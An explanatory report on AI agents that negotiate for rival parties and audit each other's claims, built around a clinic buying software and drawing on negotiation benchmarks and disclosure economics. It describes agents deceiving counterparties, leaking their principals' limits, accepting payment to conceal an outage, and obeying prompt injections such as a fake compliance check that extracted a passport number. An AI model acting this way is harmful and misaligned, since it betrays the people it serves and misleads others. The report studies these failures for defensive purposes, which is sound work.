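# AI agents that audit the agents of rival parties

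## What does it mean for one party's AI agent to audit another's?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions for someone, such as sending offers, making payments or running code. People and firms now use agents to buy from, sell to and negotiate with others, some of whom have agents of their own. Each agent then has reason to check what comes from the other side. In rival auditing, an agent examines the claims, records or products of a party whose interests oppose those of the person or organisation it works for. The usual alternative is oversight by someone trusted to protect those who could be harmed, such as a regulator or an independent inspector.

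Suppose a clinic wants scheduling software. Its agent is negotiating with the agent of a vendor, which asks $30,000 a year. The clinic will pay at most $24,000. Economists call that figure its reservation value, meaning the worst terms it would accept. During the talks the vendor's agent makes four claims:

1. The quote follows the vendor's published price formula.
2. The service was up for 99.9% of last year.
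3. The vendor built the delivered program from the same code that reviewers examined.
4. The vendor will not use what it learns in these talks to raise the clinic's price later.

The price claim concerns a computation. If the formula is $6,000 plus $1,200 for each clinician, and the clinic has 20 clinicians, the result is $30,000, which the clinic's agent can work out without trusting anything the vendor tells it. This check does not show that other clinics pay the formula price, and the agent cannot do it if the formula uses a number that the vendor keeps private, such as its forecast of how heavily the clinic will load its servers.

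The uptime claim is about the past year, so an auditor can't test it directly and has to rely on logs, most of them the vendor's. Uptime of 99.9% allows about 8 hours and 45 minutes of downtime a year, so a single nine-hour outage would make the claim false. The two sides could also disagree about what counts as downtime, such as planned maintenance at night or an hour when the servers responded but patients could not book.

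The claim about the code at least concerns a program that exists now and can be examined. Someone who had both the program and the reviewed code could try to establish whether one came from the other. That would not show whether the reviewers did their work well.

The promise about later prices is still unsupported, because no file could confirm it on the day of the sale, and even afterwards it is hard to tell whether the vendor kept it. Suppose the clinic's agent lets slip the $24,000 limit, the two sides agree on $21,000, and a year later the vendor asks for exactly $24,000. This looks like a broken promise, but the vendor's costs may have risen. To know, the clinic would need to know what the vendor would have charged without the information.

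### Who acts for whom

The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. The clinic is the principal of one agent and the vendor is the principal of the other. To the clinic, the vendor and the vendor's agent are both the counterparty. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reserves the word "agent" for a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. The vendor's negotiator is an agent in this sense because it can change its offer after a refusal, while a web page that returns a price is not.

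Such products reached a mass public in late 2026. Meta launched Muse, which books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up, and shopping was the most common use (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). On December 2, OpenAI opened its own personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Companies were already using agents to negotiate supplier contracts by July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*), and in September Meta announced a Muse for small businesses in *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026).

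Contracts with an agent on each side are probably still less common than these launches suggest. Most firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 kept their outward-facing agents to narrow jobs such as answering customer queries. Agents already check the other side in small ways. In one use that OpenAI lists in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

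Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade, would not call an agent autonomous if a human has to confirm each transaction. Confirmation lets the principal check its own agent, but is much less useful for checking the counterparty. A clinic manager who approves a $23,000 purchase sees the price and perhaps the contract, but has no better view of the vendor's logs than the agent had.

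### Deceiving for a principal and failing one

If the 99.9% figure is false and the vendor's agent has logs that contradict it, the agent deceives the clinic for the vendor's benefit by repeating the figure. If the clinic's agent answers "$24,000" when asked about its budget, it fails the clinic without deceiving anyone.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, use the sale of a used car to catalogue failures of this second sort. The seller's agent may name the seller's minimum price, give in to an ultimatum, hint that the seller is in a hurry, or write the minimum into a draft advertisement. They also count refusals of the principal's own reasonable requests, since an agent that refused everything would leak nothing but be useless. An agent may also end up serving someone else. This can happen through prompt injection, in which outside text is written so that the agent reads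 it as an instruction, or through the company that operates the agent. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The company behind the buyer's agent would then earn money from the seller. This gives a buyer a reason to ask whether Muse favours sellers who pay, though it does not show that Muse does so.

Loyalty and honesty are separate properties, and a measure of one can miss the other. Li and Shi count an agent as successful if it advances its principal's task without leaking secrets, breaching limits, giving in to pressure or refusing too much. An agent that invented an uptime figure to close a sale could meet all these conditions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to covering such a lie. It takes five duties from American agency law (loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candor and diligence)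 and defines candor as making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf, so the vendor's agent would breach a duty even if the lie won the sale. But Liu's reported candor figure covers agents that misstate an offer to their own principal. The benchmark comes with a method for judging lies told to the counterparty, which Liu does not use in the results.

Rival auditing mainly helps catch deception that an agent commits on its principal's behalf. The clinic's agent has good reason to expose a false uptime figure from the vendor's agent. But if the clinic's agent gives away its limit, the vendor's agent has no reason to warn the clinic and will more likely hold out for $24,000. Each principal therefore still has to watch its own agent, including when that agent is the auditor. The clinic also can't easily tell whether a false figure is a lie or a mistake. The vendor may have given its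 agent a doctored log, or the agent may have made the number up, as language models sometimes do. Both harm the clinic equally but call for different remedies.

### Checking, auditing and monitoring

An agent that checks claims during a negotiation has to keep pace with the talks. The clinic's agent sees messages and whatever files the vendor's agent attaches. It can calculate, search public sources, ask a follow-up question or threaten to leave. This is enough to check the price formula, at least where all the inputs are public, but rarely enough to check the other three claims. An agent that contests every sentence will also lose deals worth having. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news story that relays the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been considering how wary an agent should be of a rival's agent and wants it to be sceptical but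 not excessively suspicious.

Auditing in the narrower sense means examining a record, a program or a model outside the conversation. This is difficult because the audited party usually made the record. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a case similar to the clinic's, in which a company's agent asks a cloud provider to renew a service. The provider sees a valid request, but it cannot see what the employee originally asked for, what limits the agent had, or whether something altered the task on the way. The company can hand over its own log, but the provider would then have only the company's word that the log is accurate.

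Li and Xia propose a conceptual design and don't test a system, but their distinctions help in assessing the uptime log. A signature can show that the log came from the vendor (authenticity), and other techniques can show that nobody has changed it since the vendor signed it (integrity). Neither shows that the log is complete, since a vendor could sign and preserve a log that leaves out a bad day in March. The clinic and the vendor also need to agree on what "up" means. Even a true and complete log doesn't settle whether the clinic has enough evidence to sign the contract, or what the law or the contract entitles it to if the uptime figure falls short. It is easy to mistake a check on one of these points for a check on all of them.

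An audit may also examine the rival's agent itself. The clinic might check, for instance, whether the vendor's agent quotes a higher price to a buyer who mentions a large budget. The vendor might also want to audit the clinic's agent, for example to check that the clinic authorised it to sign. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has explored a document, signed by the user, that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. A counterparty could use a similar document to check an agent's authority, but it would not show whether the agent was keeping to its task and rules.

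The clinic can check the promise about later prices only by monitoring over time. It would have to record what its agent disclosed and compare the renewal quote with earlier ones and, if possible, with what similar clinics pay. By the time of the renewal, the vendor may be running a different model with different instructions. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient, so deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. The promise therefore has to bind the vendor, even if the agent that made it is no longer in use.

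### Four tests for a substitute

A trusted overseer is a monitor that people believe acts for those who could be harmed, and that has access to the facts and the power to act on what it finds. That belief can be mistaken, and a real inspector may be slow, underfunded or too friendly with the firms it inspects. A fair comparison of rival agents with trusted overseers includes flawed overseers as well as ideal ones.

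Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible, so that the humans responsible can interpret it and intervene. The overseer's motives raise fewer problems inside a single organisation, where the overseer and the agents work for the same employer, than between a clinic and a vendor, where nobody can take motives for granted. A substitute for a trusted overseer therefore has to meet four conditions: it can see enough, it gains by finding and reporting the truth, it is competent enough, and its findings have consequences. Meeting three of these does not make up for failing the fourth. For example, an auditor with skill and motive but no logs can only guess.

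How much the clinic's agent can see depends largely on the vendor. The price formula is public, but the agent gets the logs and source code only if the vendor hands them over, and it will probably never see the vendor's later discussions about pricing. New technical standards do not necessarily change this. Meta is working with partners such as Walmart on a common way for personal agents to deal with companies. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* introduces the resulting standard, which lets each company decide what visiting agents can do. That is reasonable for a shop, but in an audit it lets the audited party set the terms of access.

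The clinic's agent may have a stronger motive than a salaried inspector to look hard for faults, because a fault it can prove brings the price down. But its reward depends on the clinic's bill, and an honest report won't always lower that bill. If the logs show that the service was even better than the vendor claimed, the agent gains by keeping quiet. It may also gain by making a false accusation that the vendor cannot refute. Or suppose it finds a ten-hour outage that the vendor concealed, and the vendor offers the software for $23,000 in return for silence. If the agent accepts, the clinic pays $1,000 less than its limit, but the vendor's other customers and the patients who could not book never learn of the outage.

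How well an agent can audit depends on the claim it is checking. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in fields such as software, where a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle more in fields such as law, where judging the work takes a qualified practitioner. The clinic's agent should therefore be better at checking the price formula, and perhaps the code, than at judging whether the contract defines downtime misleadingly. Its success also depends on the vendor's agent, which may run on a stronger model and may have had much the same conversation with hundreds of clinics.

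If the audit finds a problem during the talks, the clinic can easily refuse the deal. After the sale, its remedies depend on what the parties arranged beforehand, which in turn depends on the rules the two organisations share. Mao and colleagues describe one arrangement, the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds the buyer's payment in escrow until an "evaluator agent" has assessed the delivered work, so the findings affect payment. The evaluator is a referee rather than a rival of either side, so both have to trust it, and Mao and colleagues count it as a new target for attackers. The clinic would face a similar difficulty if it produced evidence of an outage and the vendor answered with a log that showed none. Someone other than the two agents would have to decide which record to accept. Li and Xia call this role the adjudicator, which can be a person, institution or procedure that both sides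 recognise or that has legal authority to settle the dispute.

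## How well do AI agents protect the people they negotiate for?

The clinic's agent is useful as an auditor only if it does not harm the clinic. It could cause harm by paying too much, telling the vendor how much the clinic is willing to pay, or following an instruction the vendor has hidden in a message. Researchers have measured each of these failures, mostly in simulated markets.

### Unequal agents

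Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the company let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without human approval. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the one market whose deals people carried out.

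Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Since the same people offered the same goods in all four, Anthropic could compare what an item sold for under each model. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and for $65 when represented by Opus.

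Some of the figures make Opus's advantage look larger than they should. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 effect of the buyer's model, perhaps because the two averages cover different goods. Anthropic acknowledges that even the smaller estimates could be somewhat high if Opus was also better at picking out good opportunities.

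Other experiments also found that the choice of model matters, but they differ on how much. In consumer purchases simulated by Zhu and colleagues (2025), buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, according to the Stanford HAI article *The art of the automated negotiation*. On a $23,000 software contract, that would be $460 a year. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated online businesses and bargained with suppliers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, won 81% of the available bargaining range, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, won 60%. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply contracts, found that more capable models realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

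Yale has publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models that examines which model wins and why. But the announcement does not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

Project Deal suggests that the clinic could not make up for a weaker model with better instructions. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell more often or pay less, and they sold at higher prices almost entirely because they asked for more. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees sent agents to trade books. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times, and again the model made more difference than the instructions.

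Instructions mattered more in a contest at MIT. Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and had the agents play each other in over 180,000 negotiations. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) they report that warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. This is compatible with Project Deal's result. Project Deal's instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes, whereas the contestants refined their prompts to win, and with 69 people Project Deal was too small to detect small effects anyway. A carefully written prompt may well help the clinic, though just adding a line that tells the agent to be tough probably won't.

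Even so, the best language models negotiate at the level of MBA students, according to *PieArena* (2026), which set models against each other in business-school negotiation cases and collected 167 sessions in which humans negotiated. But the clinic's vendor can buy the same skill, or better, and spread the cost over hundreds of customers.

### Losing without noticing

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the bundles of things they had bought and sold. Participants did not know what differed between the markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 preferred their Haiku bundle, a split that chance could easily produce. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus deals averaged 4.05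 and Haiku deals 4.06.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence comes from only 28 people. Even if two out of three people in general preferred the better agent's bundle, a sample this small would fail to show it more than half the time. The losses were also only a few dollars each, on goods that their owners mostly wanted to get rid of. People probably care less about losing $2.45 than a procurement manager cares about losing $2,450.

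Still, an ordinary buyer is less likely to notice a price gap than the volunteers were. Anthropic could see the gap because it ran the market four times, and it let participants compare the results. The clinic will buy its software only once, so if it pays $23,000, it won't find out that a better agent would have agreed on $21,000.

Project Deal was also a friendly market. The traders were colleagues, one of whom asked for an agent that came across "as nice and not a haggler", and Anthropic did not set out to make the market competitive. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. The experiment shows that a gap between agents can move prices even among people with little wish to exploit each other, but not how large the gap becomes between firms that want to.

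In several studies, the fact that an agent closed a deal was almost no evidence that it had served its principal well. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), language models sold car options to simulated buyers who kept their willingness to pay hidden. The models closed more than 99% of the deals, but they priced too low. The best model earned an average profit of $6,749, while a program that named random prices earned $6,572 and a simple rule for making concessions earned $14,774. In *E-Commerce Bench*, every model settled at least 96% of the negotiations that it concluded with honest suppliers, so agreement rates could not separate good bargainers from poor ones. When they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models also paid more than a random reshuffling of their own earlier prices would predict.

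### What one sentence can cost

An agent owes its principal legal duties as well as a good price. Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, turns those duties into checks that a program can run on the log of a negotiation. It has 252 situations, including disputed refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. The other side plays each situation seven times, with a different tactic each time, which makes 1,764 scenarios. Liu reports results on 1,435 of them and reserved the rest for development.

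In each scenario, the agent knows its principal's reservation value and a better figure that it may accept without asking. It must ask the principal before accepting anything between the two. It also knows private facts that it doesn't need to share. Liu calls the result a faithful success if the agent reaches the correct outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

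The counterparty is a fixed program that uses templated messages. It opens with a poor offer, and each time the agent refuses, the program closes a set fraction of the gap between its current offer and a hidden cap. The cap improves if the agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or takes the matter to a higher level where one exists. If the agent states its reservation value, the program offers exactly that value and does not change its offer again.

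Suppose that the clinic's vendor would go down to $19,000 for a buyer that argued its case well, which is $5,000 below the clinic's limit. Liu measures success as the share of that range which the agent wins, so at a price *p* the clinic's surplus is

(24,000 − *p*) / (24,000 − 19,000).

Liu wrote a careful rule-based agent that averages 0.70 on this measure, which for the clinic means a price of $20,500. Liu then gave the agent one extra sentence stating its limit and changed nothing else. Every agreement landed exactly on the limit, and the surplus fell to 0.00. The clinic would then pay $24,000, which is $3,500 more a year.

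The fall to zero results from how Liu programmed the counterparty, and Liu describes it as a worst case. Language models have less surplus to lose because they gain less in the first place. When Liu inserted the sentence into the first message of two small models, their surplus fell by 0.30 and 0.32. These figures count only the pairs of runs in which both versions reached a deal and the model had not already leaked its limit.

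Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, give some reason to doubt that a vendor's real agent would exploit the information as ruthlessly as Liu's program. In negotiations over several issues at once, they told agents what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the outcomes.

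Exploiting a known limit is much simpler when price is the only issue. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models bargaining over one good, with a seller who knew its cost and a buyer who knew its value. When the agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and there was time for one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 69% of the gains. When both sides knew both figures, those sellers took 97%. If the clinic's software cost the vendor $16,000 to provide, a seller with that share would charge about $23,800. Even with six messages allowed, Grok 4.7 sellers who made the first offer took 99%, while Claude Opus 5.5 came close to an even split. How much the clinic loses from a leak therefore depends on which model the vendor uses, and the clinic may have no way to find out.

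Leaks are common, at least among the 17 open-weight models that Liu tested, which anyone can download. Depending on the model, the agent stated its client's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. In one episode, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best performer overall, sought a credit from an internet provider. It proposed $165 and added that its client would have to file a formal complaint if the credit was below $145. The agent probably meant this as a threat, but it revealed the limit to the provider's program, which settled at $145.

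The models' faithful success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, against 92% for Liu's careful rule-based agent. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. In 2% to 23% of episodes, models accepted offers they should have referred to the principal or shared a protected document without permission. In some scenarios the principal tightened the limit halfway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that satisfied only the old limit. Stanford HAI's article gives a cruder example from Zhu and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent paid $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

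These models are small or medium-sized, and Liu turned off extended reasoning in most of those that have it. The best commercial agents would probably do better, but a stern prompt may not fix the weaker ones. On the one model where Liu tried remedies, a checklist of duties made no significant difference. A set of prompts from Li and Shi's loyalty benchmark reduced breaches but cut the deal rate from 59% to 26%, so faithful success fell. A software guard blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop leaks, because it checked only the agent's binding actions and not its messages.

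### Instructions in the counterparty's messages

Four of Liu's tactics change only the counterparty's messages, not its offers, so their effects come from the wording alone. False deadlines and invented legal limits had no measurable effect on the breach rate. A pretext for asking about private information raised the rate by 4 percentage points. Prompt injection raised it by 16 points and lowered faithful success in all 17 models.

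The injected text usually looks like routine administration. In one case, text presented as an automated compliance check required agents acting for customers to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Depending on the model, agents obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. The top-scoring model obeyed 25% of the time, compared with 5% for Gemma-4-E2B, which achieved faithful success in only 25% of scenarios. A buyer who picks an agent for its bargaining results may therefore get one that is easy to hijack.

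Prompt injection also worked between agents in a negotiation contest at MIT. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes it as a strategy that "can be highly effective". Contestants may have thought of it without the organisers suggesting it, since they had every incentive to, and a vendor would too.

Frontier developers have put a lot of work into this problem. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios against the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, says the company is making big claims for its defences. Those claims may be justified, and Liu's rates should not be read as rates for the best models. But the test covered coding agents, which encounter hostile text occasionally, in a file or on a web page. Negotiation is a harsher setting in that everything an agent reads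 from the other side comes from someone who would gain by misleading it.

### When both sides see everything

If leaks hurt because one side learns too much, it may seem fairer for both sides to disclose everything. Rival auditing pushes toward this, since each agent demands to see more of what the other side has. Researchers can test the idea in artificial markets such as Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft built in 2025 and in which customers' agents negotiate and transact with businesses' agents. Erdogan and colleagues used three simpler markets, where they could calculate the best possible outcome and vary only what the agents knew.

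Full disclosure did the most damage in a double auction, where three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values the good at $100 and the seller's cost is $40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $80 and the seller ask $60, and they trade at $70. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid $50, knowing that the seller would still profit, while the seller asks $90, knowing that the buyer would still gain. They then fail to trade and lose the $60 they could have gained between them.

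With most of the models, agents achieved less of the possible gains when they knew every exact value and cost than when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked. With Claude Opus 5.5 on every side, the share fell from 95% to 64%, and with Grok 4.7 it fell from 97% to 62%. The loss was much smaller for GPT-5.1, which went from 99% to 91%, and there was almost no loss for Claude Sonnet 5.

The result does not extend to all markets. When two agents swapped only two kinds of goods, exact information lowered the total gains for GPT-6 Sol from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised them for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, where good swaps are harder to find, exact information helped nine of the ten models, while GPT-6 Sol's gains stayed about the same. Erdogan and colleagues also tested some pairs of different models. All of these pairs bargained better with full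 information when the possible gain was small, presumably because a deal was easy to miss.

These experiments disclosed what a deal was worth to each side but not whether the goods worked, and that distinction is important for the clinic. Disclosing the vendor's cost accounts could well make a deal harder to reach, but nothing in the auctions suggests that disclosing an honest uptime log would. A clinic could reasonably demand the log without asking to see the cost accounts.

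Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that received the exact figures and proposed trades that maximised the combined gain, subject to both agents' acceptance. Outcomes were close to the best possible, even though agents who dealt with each other directly in the same markets did better with less information. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a related pattern in everyday tasks such as placing a group food order or sharing a budget. In all four simulated settings, groups did worse when each person had an agent than when one agent served everyone. The users were not opponents, so the failures came more from poor coordination than from rivalry. Both results support using an intermediary that serves all sides, but the clinic and the vendor would each have to trust it with the figures they are trying to hide.

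### What this means for an auditor

Auditing exposes an agent to far more of the counterparty's text than haggling does. To check the 99.9% uptime claim, the clinic's agent might read a year of server logs, and any line could contain an instruction to treat the record as verified or to disclose the clinic's budget. The injections in Liu's benchmark were designed to make agents reveal personal details or accept offers too early. Liu did not test whether injections could also corrupt an audit finding, but an agent that hands over a passport number on request could probably also be persuaded to report favourably on a log.

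The clinic can reduce the danger by splitting the work between two agents. One could read the vendor's files without knowing the $24,000 limit, and pass on only a few figures, such as the hours of downtime in each month. The other would know the limit and negotiate, but never see the files. An instruction injected into the files could not extract the limit from the reading agent, because that agent does not know it. The instruction could still make the agent report two hours of downtime when the log shows ten, so for simple records the clinic would do better to add up the hours with an ordinary program.

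The clinic can easily catch some leaks, because it has its own agent's transcript and knows its own limit. A filter could stop any outgoing message that contains the figure $24,000 next to words such as "at most". But it would miss subtler leaks. If the agent offers $20,000, then $22,000, $23,000 and $23,500, with each increase half the size of the last, the vendor's agent can work out that the offers are approaching $24,000, even though no message states the limit. Liu's checks do not count this kind of disclosure, so the true leakage rate is higher than the benchmark's figures.

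A poor price is the hardest failure for the clinic to detect from a transcript. The clinic may have paid $2,000 more than it needed to even if every message was polite, truthful and within the agent's authority. The best evidence would be what similar clinics pay for the same software, but the clinic knows only its own price, while the vendor knows what all its customers pay.

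## When does rivalry between informed parties bring out the truth?

Even if the clinic's agent leaks nothing and obeys no injected instructions, the vendor still holds most of the facts about its own service. Whether the clinic learns them depends on what the vendor gains by releasing them and who else could release them. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly with courts, lobbyists and sellers in mind. Their models distinguish a decision maker, who needs the facts, from informants, who have them and care what the decision maker does. Here the clinic is the decision maker, the vendor is an informant, and a competing vendor that wants the contract could be another.

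Many of these models assume hard evidence, which its holder can withhold but cannot forge. A server log comes close if an independent monitoring service produced it.

### What silence gives away

Suppose the clinic knows that every vendor has such a log. A vendor with the best possible log will show it. The clinic then knows that any silent vendor has something worse, so a vendor with the second-best log will show it too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. The same reasoning applies down to the worst vendor, which the clinic can identify even if it stays silent. Economists call this unravelling, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits it to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published the result in 1981. The argument also applies to vague claims. If the vendor promises only "above 99%", a sceptical clinic will assume exactly 99%, which allows more than three and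 a half days of downtime a year. A vendor that did better therefore has a reason to give the real figure.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that the value of adding a competing informant depends on the decision maker. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the informants want. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient, but it can make up for these weaknesses if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to advance the informants' own interests. In other settings the decision maker needs both competition and scepticism.

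Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state the condition about opposed interests more exactly. If, whatever the facts are, at least one informant wants the decision maker to know them, full revelation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which nobody could gain by acting differently alone. General hostility between the informants is not enough. A competing vendor would want to expose an outage at the clinic's vendor. But if both vendors rent servers from the same cloud company, and that company has had a security breach, neither wants the clinic to hear about it. A secret payment to the one informant who would have spoken also leaves nobody willing to tell the clinic.

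The decision maker's knowledge matters just as much. The clinic can't infer anything from a missing March log unless it knows there should be one. An AI agent may help, since a model trained on many software contracts is probably better than a clinic manager at identifying which records a vendor normally keeps.

### A vendor that may have no record

Silence is harder to interpret when the silent party may have no evidence to show. In a version of the example without the price talks, the service is worth $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000 to the clinic, depending on its reliability, and each value is equally likely. With probability 0.8, the vendor has a record that proves the value. Otherwise it has no record and cannot prove that it has none.

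Suppose that only a vendor with a $10,000 record hides it. When the clinic hears nothing, either the vendor has no record (probability 0.2, average value $20,000) or it is hiding a bad one (probability 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.267, value $10,000). The clinic's best estimate is therefore

(0.2 × 20,000 + 0.267 × 10,000) / (0.2 + 0.267) ≈ $14,300.

A vendor does better by showing a $20,000 record and by withholding a $10,000 one, so the assumption holds. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) uses the same kind of weighted average for any informant that may or may not have evidence.

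The worst vendor gains about $4,300 by hiding its log. The clinic undervalues vendors that have no log by the same total amount. Its estimates are right on average, but it cannot tell an excellent service without a log from a poor service with a hidden one.

The outcome changes if a competitor monitors the service from outside and has the same record whenever the vendor does. The competitor will show the clinic any bad record, so the clinic values the worst service at $10,000 and the vendor no longer gains by staying silent. If both stay silent, the clinic can return to its original estimate of $20,000, which also helps honest vendors that have no record.

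A less well-informed competitor helps much less. Suppose that when the vendor has a bad record, the competitor has it only half the time. A bad record is then less likely when both stay silent, so the clinic's estimate after silence rises to $16,000. The worst vendor gets $10,000 when the competitor has the record and $16,000 when it does not, which averages $13,000. The competitor removes only 30% of the vendor's gain, and when it lacks the record, the clinic overvalues a bad service by more than it would with no competitor.

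| Average value the clinic puts on the worst service | No competitor | Competitor has the bad record half the time | Competitor always has the bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical clinic | $14,300 | $13,000 | $10,000 |
| Clinic that ignores silence | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

In this example, scepticism alone helps the clinic slightly more than a half-informed competitor alone. Scepticism is unnecessary only if the competitor always has the record.

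It also matters that both vendors hold the same record. Suppose the competitor instead had independent information about the service, from a survey of other clinics. Kartik and colleagues show that if disclosing and concealing cost nothing, a vendor facing such a competitor discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, though the clinic still learns something from the survey.

### Exposing the other side

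Competition can even reduce what informants reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which can reveal whether its drug works for a given consumer. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it has a more than 50% chance of working for them.

If neither company reveals its drug's results, each sells to 25% of consumers. If one reveals its results alone, its share falls to 20% and its competitor's rises to 40%. If both reveal, each gets 34%. Both would gain from revealing together, and would do so if they colluded, but each does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. The problem goes away if each company can also reveal the results for the other's drug, because each would gain by doing so.

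Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition between informants never yields less information than collusion, whatever the informants want, if the setting is what they call Blackwell-connected. This means that each informant, whatever the others reveal, can produce on its own any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. Without this condition, competition sometimes yields less information than collusion. An auditor that sees only the files the vendor chooses to hand over does not meet the condition, so access to the other side's records is part of what makes rivalry informative.

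The proof also assumes that informants cannot obscure each other's information with useless messages. AI agents can produce such messages with very little effort. A vendor's agent could answer a request for logs with 10,000 pages and leave the nine-hour outage on page 7,000. The clinic's agent would have to read everything to be sure of finding it. Gentzkow and Kamenica's informants also all speak at once. If they take turns, one may withhold a fact it would otherwise reveal, because revealing it would lead others to reveal more.

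### Advocates or a neutral investigator

In these examples the informants already have the facts. Often someone has to find them first. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two opposed advocates can be easier to motivate to do this than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that the decision maker can tie pay to the decision but not to the evidence, because the quality of evidence is hard to prove to a court enforcing the contract. When a neutral investigator finds evidence on both sides, the two pieces cancel out, and the decision, and so the pay, is the same as if the investigator had found nothing.

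Suppose the clinic will expand its contract if it sees only favourable evidence, cancel if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and otherwise renew on the same terms. Searching for either kind costs $120 and succeeds 40% of the time. An advocate for expansion is paid only if the clinic expands, which happens when the advocate finds evidence and the opponent finds none. The chance of this is 24%, so a $500 bonus just covers the cost of searching, and two advocates cost the clinic $240 on average.

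A neutral investigator would instead earn a bonus whenever the clinic either expands or cancels. Searching on one side gives a 40% chance of earning the bonus, and searching on both sides raises it only to 48%. The second search costs another $120, so the bonus has to be $1,500 to make it worthwhile, and the clinic then pays $720 on average for the same work. An investigator who could stop after the first success would do so however large the bonus.

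Advocates cost more when evidence turns up gradually. Once one side has found something, the other can no longer win outright and will stop looking unless the clinic also pays for a draw. Beniers and colleagues show that paying for draws means advocates earn more than their costs. Having them search one after the other reduces the extra pay, but the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

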